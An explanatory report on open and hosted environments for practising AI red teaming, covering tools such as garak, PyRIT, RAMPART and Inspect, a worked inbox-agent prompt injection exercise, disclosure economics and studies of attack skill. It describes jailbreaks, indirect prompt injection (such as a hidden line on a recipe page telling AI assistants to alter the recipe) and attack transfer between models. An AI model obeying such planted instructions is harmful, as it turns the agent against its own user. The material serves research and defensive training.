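# Open and Hosted Environments for Public AI Red Teaming: Independence, Access and Misuse Risk

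## What an AI red-teaming practice environment contains, and which parts can be open

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks for a user, such as reading files, sending email or running code. Red teaming differs from running a benchmark, which puts the same fixed questions to every model. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes a red-teaming tool, describes red teaming as exploration, in which novelty matters more than repeatability. People get better at it with practice, and to practice they need a system they have permission to attack.

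A jailbreak is an attack in which an input gets a model to produce something its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) should have prevented. A harmless example is Bad Words, a game that the research group LMSYS launched with its *RedTeam Arena* (2024), in which the player wins by persuading a model to say a particular rude word.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the agent against its user. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. For example, a recipe page might contain a line, invisible to human readers, asking any AI assistant to double the garlic. A user who asked for a summary of the recipe would then get the wrong amount, with no sign that it had been changed. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak, and the attacker may never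 talk to the agent.

A practice environment is a set-up in which people attack or defend an AI system as an exercise. On a hosted platform, the exercise runs on the operator's servers, and the operator sets the rules, sees the activity and can remove users. An open environment is one whose code anyone may obtain, inspect, change and run without the operator's permission. A model-neutral environment can test models from any developer on equal terms, and none of those developers controls it. Discussions of openness often confuse these properties. Looking at the components separately helps distinguish them, because an environment can have some open components and some closed ones.

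### The parts of an environment

The target model is the AI model under attack. If it is an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and its developer cannot recall it or monitor its use. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. The learner reaches it through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model, using a key that links each request to a billed account. The learner must also follow the developer's usage policy. As *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) uses the term, a usage policy sets out which uses a company accepts, and breaking it also breaks the legally binding terms of service.

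The vendor's safeguards also come with the key, which can make it unclear what a learner is attacking. *Model Providers*, a documentation page for Inspect, the testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes several of these safeguards. Classifiers on Anthropic's Claude 5 models can decline a request, and Inspect has a setting that passes the declined request to another Claude model. A learner who uses this setting should check which model her attack succeeded against. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block content in five categories, including a "none" option. Two people attacking the same Gemini model may therefore face different defences, and their attack success rates (successful attacks divided by attempts) are hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

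The target is set within a scenario, which includes a role for the model, a goal for the attacker and some rule about what counts as cheating. Microsoft's Playground Labs, 12 exercises from a course at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, keep their scenarios in a single text file. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, anyone can edit the file and run a script to generate a different set. The goal can be made more or less harmful without changing the technique. Three of the easier labs teach the same method of leading a model on over several turns, but the goal in two of them is to get weapon instructions, and in the third it is only to get profanity about inflation.

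Deriv, an online trading company, had a model write the scenarios. Deriv AI's *Security through transparency* describes an open sandbox for the company's staff in which a user enters a job role and a difficulty level and receives a new challenge, such as a contract review for someone in the legal team. The model can keep producing new scenarios, but nobody tests them before they reach the learner. A closed platform lacks this flexibility, but its operator can test each exercise beforehand and give everyone the same one.

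A sandbox is an isolated space in which the agent's actions have no effect on anything real. A mock web page or a fake inbox is enough for simple exercises, but agents that run code need stronger isolation. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it could break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. Inspect keeps the model outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model asks to run. The institute provides versions ranging from ordinary containers, which package software apart from the rest of the machine, to virtual machines for high-risk tests. With an open sandbox, the learner can examine every part of the isolation but must also set it up correctly.

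The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and it can be a program, a model or a person. Programs are the cheapest and most predictable if the goal is concrete enough. Microsoft's RAMPART, a framework for testing agents, includes judges that check whether the agent used a certain tool, whether its reply contained certain text, or whether some side effect occurred. But a judge can only assess what it can observe. RAMPART's documentation page *Authoring Tests* distinguishes between agents that report both tool use and side effects, agents that report only tool use, and agents that return only text. A text-only agent could do what the attacker wanted and then write "all done", and the judge could not detect that the attack had succeeded.

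Model judges can handle vaguer goals, but they can make users of open code dependent on a company's model again. PyRIT is Microsoft's open framework for scripting attacks. In the simplest set-up on its *Configuration* page, the user names one model, which PyRIT uses by default to rewrite prompts, play the attacker and score the results. A learner who points everything at one company's API therefore uses that company's model as attacker, target and judge. PyRIT lets her replace any of the three, but a beginner may not notice that they are separate choices.

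Many environments also include an attack library, a stock of known techniques ready to run. NVIDIA's garak consists almost entirely of one. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a model fail, and pairs them with detectors that check the replies for that failure. By default garak asks for five replies to each prompt, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Libraries can also turn one finding into many attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Help Net Security in *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* that the company's incident team had used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability and test its fixes against all of them. When the library is open, anyone can check which attacks a claim of "passed" covered. Anyone can also read the attacks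 and add to them, including people with bad intentions.

Environments differ in where they store logs and whether those logs remain after a test. Garak writes a report of each run to a file on the user's machine, along with a separate list of the attacks that worked. PyRIT can keep its records in temporary memory, in a local database or in Microsoft's cloud. These settings control only the environment's own records, and a model vendor reached through an API may keep others. Deriv's sandbox, for example, holds the user's key in memory and discards everything when the container stops, which the company calls "no persistence". That is true of the container, but if the target is Claude or ChatGPT, every prompt has still gone to Anthropic or OpenAI.

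### Open code and a free choice of model

The Playground Labs are the clearest example of open code with a closed dependency. Anyone can download, alter and run them on a laptop, but as Microsoft publishes them, they need an address and key for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and a second Azure model for processing text. A learner without an Azure account has the code but no model to attack. She could rewrite the connection, since the code is open, but the beginners who most need the twelve exercises are less likely to take on that programming.

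PyRIT, also from Microsoft, lets users move the same attack from OpenAI to another vendor or to a model on their own machine by changing just three settings (an address, a key and a model name). Munoz and Minnich (2024) presented the framework as "model- and platform-agnostic".

Hosted platforms can also offer a wide choice of targets. An indirect-injection contest on Arena, the hosted platform of the AI security company Gray Swan, covered 13 frontier models, as reported in Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026. Participants can attack models from competing developers without an API key for any of them, but they cannot bring their own model. Hosted environments can also use open code. LMSYS ran RedTeam Arena as a public website and released it as open source, and Microsoft sells a hosted red-teaming agent that it built on the open PyRIT.

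The table classifies seven widely used tools under this scheme. The licences for garak, PyRIT and Inspect match those listed in *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) by the comparison site Agent Security Index, which took them from the projects' code pages on 9 November 2026. BlackIce, described in *BLACKICE* by Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald of the data company Databricks, combines 14 existing tools in one container so that users don't have to resolve conflicts between installations.

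| Tool and maker | What it does | Code | Models it can attack | What the learner supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground Labs (Microsoft) | 12 ready-made exercises in a chat window | Open source | Models on Azure OpenAI, unless the user rewrites the connection | Docker, Python, Azure account and key |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Scripted attacks over one or many turns, with scoring | Open source, MIT licence | Any model or application with an address, including local ones | A target, and a model to act as judge |
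| RAMPART (Microsoft) | Repeatable pass-or-fail safety tests for agents | Open source, version 0.1.0 | Any agent for which the user writes a connector | The agent and the connector |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Scans a model with a library of known attacks | Open source, Apache 2.0 licence | Local models and most commercial APIs | A target |
| Inspect (UK AISI) | Evaluations of models and agents, with sandboxes | Open source, MIT licence | Local models, developers' APIs and cloud services | A target and a test, plus a sandbox for agents |
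| BlackIce (Databricks) | Bundles 14 tools, garak and PyRIT among them | Open source; the bundled tools have licences of their own | Whatever the bundled tools support | Docker and a target |
| Arena (Gray Swan) | Hosted challenges and competitions | Runs only on the operator's servers | Those that Gray Swan selects, from several developers | An account |

PyRIT, RAMPART, garak, Inspect and BlackIce can all work with models from rival developers, so they meet the technical half of the definition of model-neutral. The half about control is harder to meet because most of the makers have commercial interests in models. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Databricks have each released their own models, and Gray Swan offered paid access to a chatbot called Cygnet under its *Terms of Service* (2024). Among the makers in the table, only the UK AISI has had no model on the market. An open licence reduces this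 problem considerably, since users who dislike a maker's decisions can copy the code and continue without the maker, though somebody then has to maintain the copy. Even one company's tools can get out of sync. Microsoft's *Installation* guide for RAMPART pairs it with PyRIT 0.13.0, although PyRIT had reached version 1.1.0 by September 2026.

### One exercise, run two ways

A simple practice environment could contain an agent that sorts a user's inbox, and whose only tool labels messages "urgent", "routine" or "junk". The learner plays a shop announcing a sale on socks, and she wins if the agent marks her message urgent. She can only write the email. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which opened with *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), had the same structure. Participants sent an email into a simulated mail service, a user then asked the assistant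 an ordinary question, and the attack counted if the assistant made a specified tool call.

The learner first picks a target, which can be an open-weight model that she runs on her own computer with a program such as Ollama. SitePoint, a site for web developers, says a small model of 7 billion parameters needs at least 8 gigabytes of memory and will run slowly with that much. It recommends 16 or more for somewhat larger models. After the download, nobody else sees what she types, and nobody can block it or withdraw the model. She pays for the hardware and electricity, and the practice is less realistic because a model that fits on a laptop is seldom the one a company would trust with its email.

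Alternatively, she can use her own API key for a commercial model, which gives her a stronger target but means she pays for each request. The vendor receives every version of the sock email, can refuse to process it, and can close her account. If several learners share one key, the operator of their environment can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which OpenAI offers as a feature to help it detect individual users. The open code and the laptop are the same in either case, and the address she enters in a settings file determines whether her session is completely private or supervised.

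Next she has to build the exercise. RAMPART runs attacks and judges them, but according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the framework, users have to connect it to their agent themselves. She writes the little mail agent, fills an inbox with invented messages and puts both in a container without access to her real email. Nobody reviews this work, so she could connect the agent to her real inbox by mistake and defeat the sandbox before the exercise begins. The main barrier is programming skill, which is why Deriv gave its staff a chat window instead.

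She then writes her email, and RAMPART plants it before sending the user's request to sort the inbox. Because she controls every part, she can read the agent's instructions, remove one defence and try again to find out what that defence contributed. Hosted platforms can offer some of this too. Microsoft noted in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) that participants knew all the defences. They could adapt their attacks to each defence but could not switch any of them off.

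She uses a judge that checks only whether the labelling tool attached "urgent" to her message. A single run proves little, because the same email can succeed once and fail the next time against the same model. The sample test in Microsoft's *Quickstart* for RAMPART makes three runs and passes the agent if at least 80 per cent of them are safe. All three must therefore be safe, since two out of three is only 67 per cent. Suppose the sock email succeeds one time in five. The chance that three independent runs are all safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the agent passes about half the time. If she required twenty safe runs out of twenty, it would pass about 1 per cent of the time. The extra seventeen runs would take more time on a local model and cost money on a commercial one.

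RAMPART can write the results to a folder on her machine. She may publish, keep or delete them, and no operator can later revoke her access to the exercise.

To run it on a hosted arena such as Gray Swan's Arena, she would first need an account. Under the 2025 rules, participants had to be 18 or over, could register only once and could not take part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. (Gray Swan launched a redesigned Arena in October 2026.) She would not need a key, a capable computer or Python, but the operator could tell which account made each attempt.

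She cannot set the sock exercise herself and has to hope for one like it. She has a reasonable chance, because Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, the Arena's practice area, has offered new challenges every Wednesday in categories that include agents and indirect injection. Gray Swan would supply the inbox, the agent and the sandbox, but it would also choose the target and might not tell her what it was. For the Arena's 2025 agent contest, the post *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* advertised anonymous models from several developers. Anonymity stops participants from favouring particular models, but it also makes it harder for a learner to work out why an email that worked on one model failed on the next.

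The rules also limited how she could work. Gray Swan required people to write their entries by hand, without scripts or bots, so she could not repeat the sock email automatically as she did at home. She also could not discuss a working attack with other participants until the company had awarded all the prizes for that challenge, unless the challenge had its own rule. Hosted contests do not have to impose these restrictions. LLMail-Inject, for example, accepted entries from programs. She did not control the judging either. In the 2025 contest, automated judges and the UK AISI assessed the entries, and the Arena's general rules made the judges' decisions final. At home she could have read the judge's code and corrected it, but a stranger has more reason to believe a result that she did not score herself.

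Her attempts stay on Gray Swan's servers, and by entering she gives the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share them for any purpose. Participants also accept the terms of service, as stated on Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page for a contest at that security conference in 2025. The July 2024 version lets the company monitor use and suspend anyone whose activity poses a security risk. It also permits a suspension when a supplier cuts off a service the company needs. A model developer with which the learner has no account or contract can therefore end her exercise indirectly by withdrawing from the platform. Gray Swan would still have its licence to her sock emails after she lost access to the target.

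## The theoretical case for and against open practice

Both sides of the red-teaming debate have borrowed heavily from an older debate in computer security about whether to publish a system's code or a particular flaw in it. Those arguments need some adjustment, because an open practice environment doesn't have to publish either. It gives people a way to find flaws and get better at finding them, and someone who learns on open tools can still report her findings privately to the vendor.

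### Security without secrecy

The oldest argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Designs eventually leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. By the same reasoning, publishing a set of attacks and the code that scores them should not harm a secure model.

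A cipher's security depends on a short secret key that its owner can change quickly, but a language model has no such key. Its resistance to jailbreaks depends on its training and the filters around it, and nobody has a reliable way to make a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about both. Keeping these details secret may therefore give the vendor some time, even if it is a poor defence.

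How long secrecy delays attackers depends on how they can probe. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) contrasted the motto "no security through obscurity" with the military motto "loose lips sink ships", and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. His answer, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders.

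| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. It helps protect a minefield because a soldier who misjudges where the mines are doesn't get a second try. A hacker, however, can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from each attempt. Chatbots are much more like firewalls, so hiding a filter's rules only delays people who can keep sending the chatbot prompts.

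*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explained that Swire's model uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A host can lower L by limiting attempts or closing accounts. On a user's own laptop, L is as high as it can be because the user has unlimited attempts and a full view of the defences, which also make the laptop a good place to learn. Swire made an exception for surveillance, where secrecy greatly helps the watcher. A platform could reasonably publish its exercises but keep its abuse detection methods secret.

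### Whether more finders make a system safer

Open-source programmers like to say that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow. If more people look for a flaw, someone finds it sooner, the vendor fixes it sooner, and attackers have less time to use it. But openness also helps attackers find flaws. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* showed that under idealised conditions it helps attackers and defenders equally.

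His proof starts from a standard result about software testing. After t hours of testing and repair, a large system fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing are then only as effective as t/λ hours with open source, so the system would fail at a rate of about λK/t for someone who had the source. But bugs are also λ times harder for attackers to find, so the rate for them is about K/t, the same as for an open system.

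The result holds if the bugs are numerous and independent, people find them at random, and the vendor fixes each one immediately. Anderson wanted to draw attention to the cases where these conditions fail, and AI systems seem to violate several of them, including independence. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs went largely unexamined for years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Jailbreaks may be related in the same way, so that discovering one technique helps people find others like it.

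Quick repair is another. Anderson cited a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. He also calculated that if a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to turn up, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having already found that bug. A language model accepts any text, so it is plausibly closer to this extreme than an operating system.

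Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding flaws does any measurable good. Imagine that a well-meaning researcher is the first to find one. If she discloses it, attackers learn about it and exploit users who are slow to install the fix, at a cost Rescorla called C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p_r. The attacker then exploits it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

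p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private exploitation did a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, for example, the chance of rediscovery would have to exceed 80 per cent. Rescorla looked for evidence in a public database of software flaws. If people were using up the supply of flaws, the rate of discovery should fall, but he found no clear decline in the four operating-system releases he examined. Even on the reading most favourable to disclosure, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years. If the supply is that large, two people will seldom find the same flaw.

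Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with data from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14 (7.7 per cent) had a second, independent finder before the patch came out. Used directly in Rescorla's inequality, this rate would justify disclosure only if private exploitation did more than 12 times as much harm as public exploitation. But the rate is a minimum, because it leaves out attackers, who don't report what they find, and covers only the time Microsoft spent on each patch. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and found that reports of its oldest flaws did decline, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. They had deliberately chosen a system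 whose developers put security first.

Two details of this exchange matter more for AI than the old numbers do. Ozment suggested that people rediscover flaws partly because they use similar tools, and AI red teamers share tools heavily. Everyone who runs garak with its default settings sends much the same attacks. Rediscovery is therefore probably common, which strengthens the case for reporting a flaw before an attacker finds it. Rescorla noted that his calculations change if a vendor can repair a flaw without revealing it. The vendor of a hosted model can often do this by changing a filter on its own servers, which avoids much of C_pub. On this reasoning, openness does most good when learners practise with open tools and then report privately to a vendor that can fix the model centrally. Rescorla's doubts also apply mainly to new examples of known types of flaw, and he accepted that research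 into new types and defences could well be worthwhile.

### Judges who don't depend on the judged

A developer gains customers if its model passes a safety test, and whoever controls a test can make it easier to pass, so developers shouldn't control the tests of their own models. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes Swire's later work, which separates two motives a company may have for secrecy: keeping information from attackers and keeping it from competitors. An outsider who knows only that a test result is confidential can't tell which motive applies.

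Anderson wrote that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release, and that vendors sometimes ship a fix only after television publicity. He and two colleagues disclosed flaws in cash-machine systems at a trial, and in February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting them. The three had published their report just before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

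This is a good argument for independence, but independence doesn't require open code. A government institute can test models in private, and so can a hosted arena that no developer owns. Publishing a judge also lets a developer tune its model against it until the model passes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes something similar with Grover, a system that writes and detects fake news. When Grover's creators filtered its articles through the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards. An environment could publish the judge's code and hold back some test cases, so that people can check the scoring without being able to prepare for every test.

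### Attackers who would get the tools anyway

Supporters of openness often argue that withholding a tool mostly deprives defenders, because serious attackers can obtain or build what they need anyway. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes this view from two writers at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They wrote in 2024 that adversaries will often obtain such tools even if nobody publishes the code, and reported a general consensus among security experts that open tools help defenders more than they help attackers.

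François and colleagues reported on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The convening's position is that openness can improve safety because outsiders can inspect models and tools, many groups can build their own protections, and people from different cultures can decide what counts as harm. Contributors to the paper included staff of Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral, which have an interest in open AI. François and colleagues also acknowledged that defences against prompt injection in agents were limited. This matters because the benefit of open attack tools depends on defenders being able to act on what they learn.

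The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that attempts to limit who can use capable models are futile, because comparable open models arrive within months, and that the limits hold back defenders. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). Both cited Hugging Face, which used an open model to analyse an intrusion after closed models refused.

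Shevlane and Dafoe reply that attackers vary in skill, and that it is a mistake to reason only about the most capable. An expert would have built the tool herself and gains little from its publication, and someone with no relevant skill gains little because he can't use it. The gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone" between them, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The size of this zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A paper describing an idea helps people who can turn it into code, while ready-made code also helps people who can't. An exercise with a chat window, a clear goal and instant scoring would presumably help people with even less skill, and the same features make it good for teaching.

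The same reasoning applies to defenders. A large AI company would probably discover most common attacks without a public tool, so the defenders who gain most from open practice are likely to be students and small firms. CISA's claim may be true of well-funded criminals, but it is weak evidence on whether an open environment would create new attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which tend to be harder to change than software. That reason is weaker for flaws in an AI system itself, because the system's owner can at least try to fix them.

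### Release, repair and exclusion

The objections to open environments mostly concern control after release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. The same is true of open code, so the publisher of an open exercise can't withdraw it if harms become clear later, whereas a hosted platform can close the exercise. This is a reason to publish more cautiously, but it is weaker for environments than for models, because a library of attacks loses some of its value as vendors defend against them, while a powerful model keeps its abilities. Hosted platforms can't undo everything either, since a user who loses her account still knows the techniques she learned there.

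A second worry, which experiments have tested, is that attacks may transfer between models. If they do, someone can practise privately on a small downloaded model and then attack a commercial one, whose vendor sees only the finished attempt. Defenders can respond that transfer helps them too, because every vendor can learn from a weakness found on a laptop. But defenders still have to build and install a fix, while an attacker can use the technique as it is.

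A model is harder to repair when its weights are already on other people's computers. Shevlane and Dafoe included centralisation among the factors that decide whether disclosure helps defenders. The owner of a website can fix it for everyone at once. But when a researcher in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Downloaded models are closer to the locks, since a developer can release a better version but can't make anyone install it.

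The harm from publishing an attack technique depends on who the victim is. With a jailbreak, the person running the model is also the attacker. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users of open-weight models can remove safeguards by further training, so a published jailbreak gives them little they couldn't already get. In an indirect prompt injection, the person running the model is the victim. A small company whose email agent uses last year's weights is worse off if the technique becomes public and nobody updates the agent. The company may be able to restrict the agent's tools without changing the weights, but only if someone there knows to do it. An open environment therefore needs more care when it teaches indirect prompt injection than when it teaches jailbreaking.

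The last objection is that a host can at least detect misuse and exclude the people responsible. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that hosts can do this reliably. Attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, for example, and their requests look alike. Detecting misuse is even harder on a red-teaming platform, because every user is there to attack. The operator has to rely on other signs, such as who the user is, whether they report what they find, and whether the same attack is later used against a real company. Exclusion also achieves little if the excluded person can download a comparable environment. It is most useful when the hosted exercises offer something that open ones don't, such as access to a stronger model.

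### An illustrative break-even

Opening an environment can attract more attackers but also get flaws fixed sooner, so its net effect depends on the size of each change. An example with invented numbers illustrates this, where exposure is the number of attackers multiplied by the days a flaw stays open. With 100 attackers and a flaw open for 30 days, exposure is 3,000 attacker-days. Suppose that opening the environment doubles the attackers to 200 but brings in enough finders to cut the time to 10 days. Exposure falls to 2,000. If nobody can patch the flaw, exposure reaches 6,000 after 30 days and keeps rising twice as fast as it would with 100 attackers.

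In general, if openness multiplies the number of attackers by a and the time by b, it reduces exposure when

a × b < 1.

If the number of attackers doubles, exposure decreases only if the time to find and repair a flaw falls by more than half, here from 30 days to under 15. More finders can shorten only the time spent finding it. Suppose finding the flaw originally took 12 days and repairing it took 18. Even if openness made discovery instant, exposure would be 200 × 18, or 3,600, which is higher than before.

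Practice also differs from disclosing a single flaw because people who have learned to attack can go on to the next flaw. In the example, openness saves 1,000 attacker-days on each flaw that the vendor can patch and adds 3,000 in the first 30 days on each one that it can't. Openness would therefore reduce total exposure only if there were more than three patchable flaws for every unpatchable one, and the ratio would have to be higher over a longer period. A hosted platform might do better than either option. If it attracted the same finders but added only 20 attackers, exposure for a patchable flaw would be 120 attackers × 10 days, or 1,200 attacker-days. This assumes that the platform could tell finders from attackers and that the people it turned away didn't practise somewhere else.

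The model counts all attackers as equal. If the 100 newcomers were beginners who succeeded a tenth as often as the others, they would add the equivalent of only 10 attackers, and openness would be a net benefit once the flaw's life fell below about 27 days. The multiplier a should also leave out people who would have learned the skill anyway, as CISA's argument implies. These corrections favor openness, but the model also ignores severity, counting a flaw that makes a chatbot rude the same as one that lets a stranger read a company's email. For the worst harms, where one success is enough, the right measure is the chance that anyone succeeds, not the total number of attacker-days. The model also leaves out the benefits of practice beyond fixing flaws, such as better research and a larger pool of people to hire.

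### Marginal risk as a test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to judge a release, based on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Their method has six steps: specify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

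For an open environment that teaches email injection, the threat might be a person with little programming experience who wants to hijack a small company's agent. The existing risk includes what that person could already do with garak, PyRIT and published research, and the existing defences include limits on what the agent may do without approval. Evidence of marginal risk would have to compare people who trained in the new environment with people who had only the older tools, because some of the untrained people could attack an agent too. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse of open models, they found six incomplete. In February 2024 they also rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, but models have become so much better at it since then that only the method is still useful.

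How risky an open environment looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the report of an earlier Columbia Convening, mentions closed models and existing technology as two baselines for open models. An open environment can look risky next to a hosted platform with a competent operator, but harmless next to the tools already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their framework isn't a complete method for deciding on a release. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or include the downsides of not releasing, and it can't account for unforeseen dangers.

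A deeper disagreement is whether to judge releases one at a time. BlackIce already bundles 14 red-teaming tools, so each additional similar tool would add very little risk. Each could pass a test of added risk even if the whole collection had made attacks much easier. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this reasoning and thought researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For another scanner much like garak, the existing tools are still the sensible baseline, because withholding the new one wouldn't remove them. But if a tool would let beginners do something that no public tool yet allows, its publisher is in effect deciding for everyone, and Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better.

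## Experiments on attack skill: training, transfer between models, and people against machines

The case for open practice depends on people getting better at attacking AI systems as they practise. They probably do, since people improve at most things they practise, but hardly anyone has measured by how much. A good experiment would test people on unfamiliar targets, train a randomly chosen half, and then test everyone on new targets. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind on AI red teaming, and the studies that come closest mostly measure confidence instead of skill.

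### Whether practice makes better testers

*Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* describes a class that Heverin taught in autumn 2025 at the Baldwin School, a girls' school in Pennsylvania. Twelve pupils watched a demonstration of jailbreaks (which the class called prompt injections) and then spent several weeks trying their own on a range of models. Their average confidence that they could carry out such a test rose from 1.08 to 4.75. Their prompts also became more inventive, moving from blunt requests for forbidden code to requests disguised as something innocent. This suggests they learned something, but Heverin was both teacher and researcher, there was no comparison class, and nobody scored the pupils on similar targets before and after. The pupils were also new to the technique at the first survey, so almost any teaching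 would have raised their confidence.

Courses in other areas of security have had mixed results. Rahartomo, Ghaleb and Ghafari (2025), in *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning*, found that players of a game about phishing became 24 per cent more aware of the threat and 30 per cent more confident. But in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of 71 students, those who learned from security flaws that a model had planted in their own code did not report gaining significantly more understanding, confidence or ability to fix flaws than the others.

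In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 university educators who took a course in writing prompts and evaluating AI answers, and then built 214 chatbots. The educators' own tests covered 91 per cent of the ordinary ways in which people later used the chatbots, but only 26 per cent of the adversarial ones. The builders repeatedly tested and revised just 14 per cent of the chatbots. The study had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the course helped. Still, after general training in AI, these educators evidently had little idea of how others would attack their work, which is what attack practice is supposed to teach.

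Beginners can succeed without much training. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) concluded from a human study that ordinary users could write working jailbreaks for the models of the time. The study provided little evidence on whether expertise helped, because all participants had some experience with language models and few rated themselves as advanced. People's results differ more on harder targets. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that in a capture-the-flag contest, where players solve security puzzles for points, 98.2 per cent of active teams completed the introductory task but only 34.1 per cent completed the last of the 11 challenges. These figures can't show whether the teams that completed the last challenge learned through practice or already had the skill.

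A proper trial wouldn't have to be very large. If 30 per cent of untrained people could beat a target and training raised this to 50 per cent, a trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. HackerOne's contest had 217 active players, so an operator with a similar number could run such a trial by giving a random half of its newcomers a practice course first.

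The best data on how people pick up attacks come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and try to talk their way into other players' accounts. Players can read in full every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent for similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached the player. Players seldom copied attacks that had almost worked.

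The same players also repaired their defences. When owners of breached accounts came back within a week, they changed their defences 78 per cent of the time, and the success rate of related attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The study was observational and used old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is good evidence that players learn both attack and defence from a working example. The copying came mostly from players who were already attacking, not from newcomers. That is mildly reassuring about open attack logs, though everyone in the game had joined a contest that rewarded attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest a test of reports that describe an attack's technique without printing its full text.

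Copying also makes it harder to measure learning. In *A Data Investigation*, an analysis of a class exercise, students who copied known attacks more than doubled their success rate. Scores on a practice platform may therefore rise because users are sharing a good prompt. To measure skill, the operator has to use new targets on which the popular prompts fail.

### Whether success on one model carries over to another

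In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of text that also worked on commercial chatbots (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). This gave people serious reason to worry that attacks practised on an open-weight model will also work on a commercial one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments). A vendor would probably notice that many queries.

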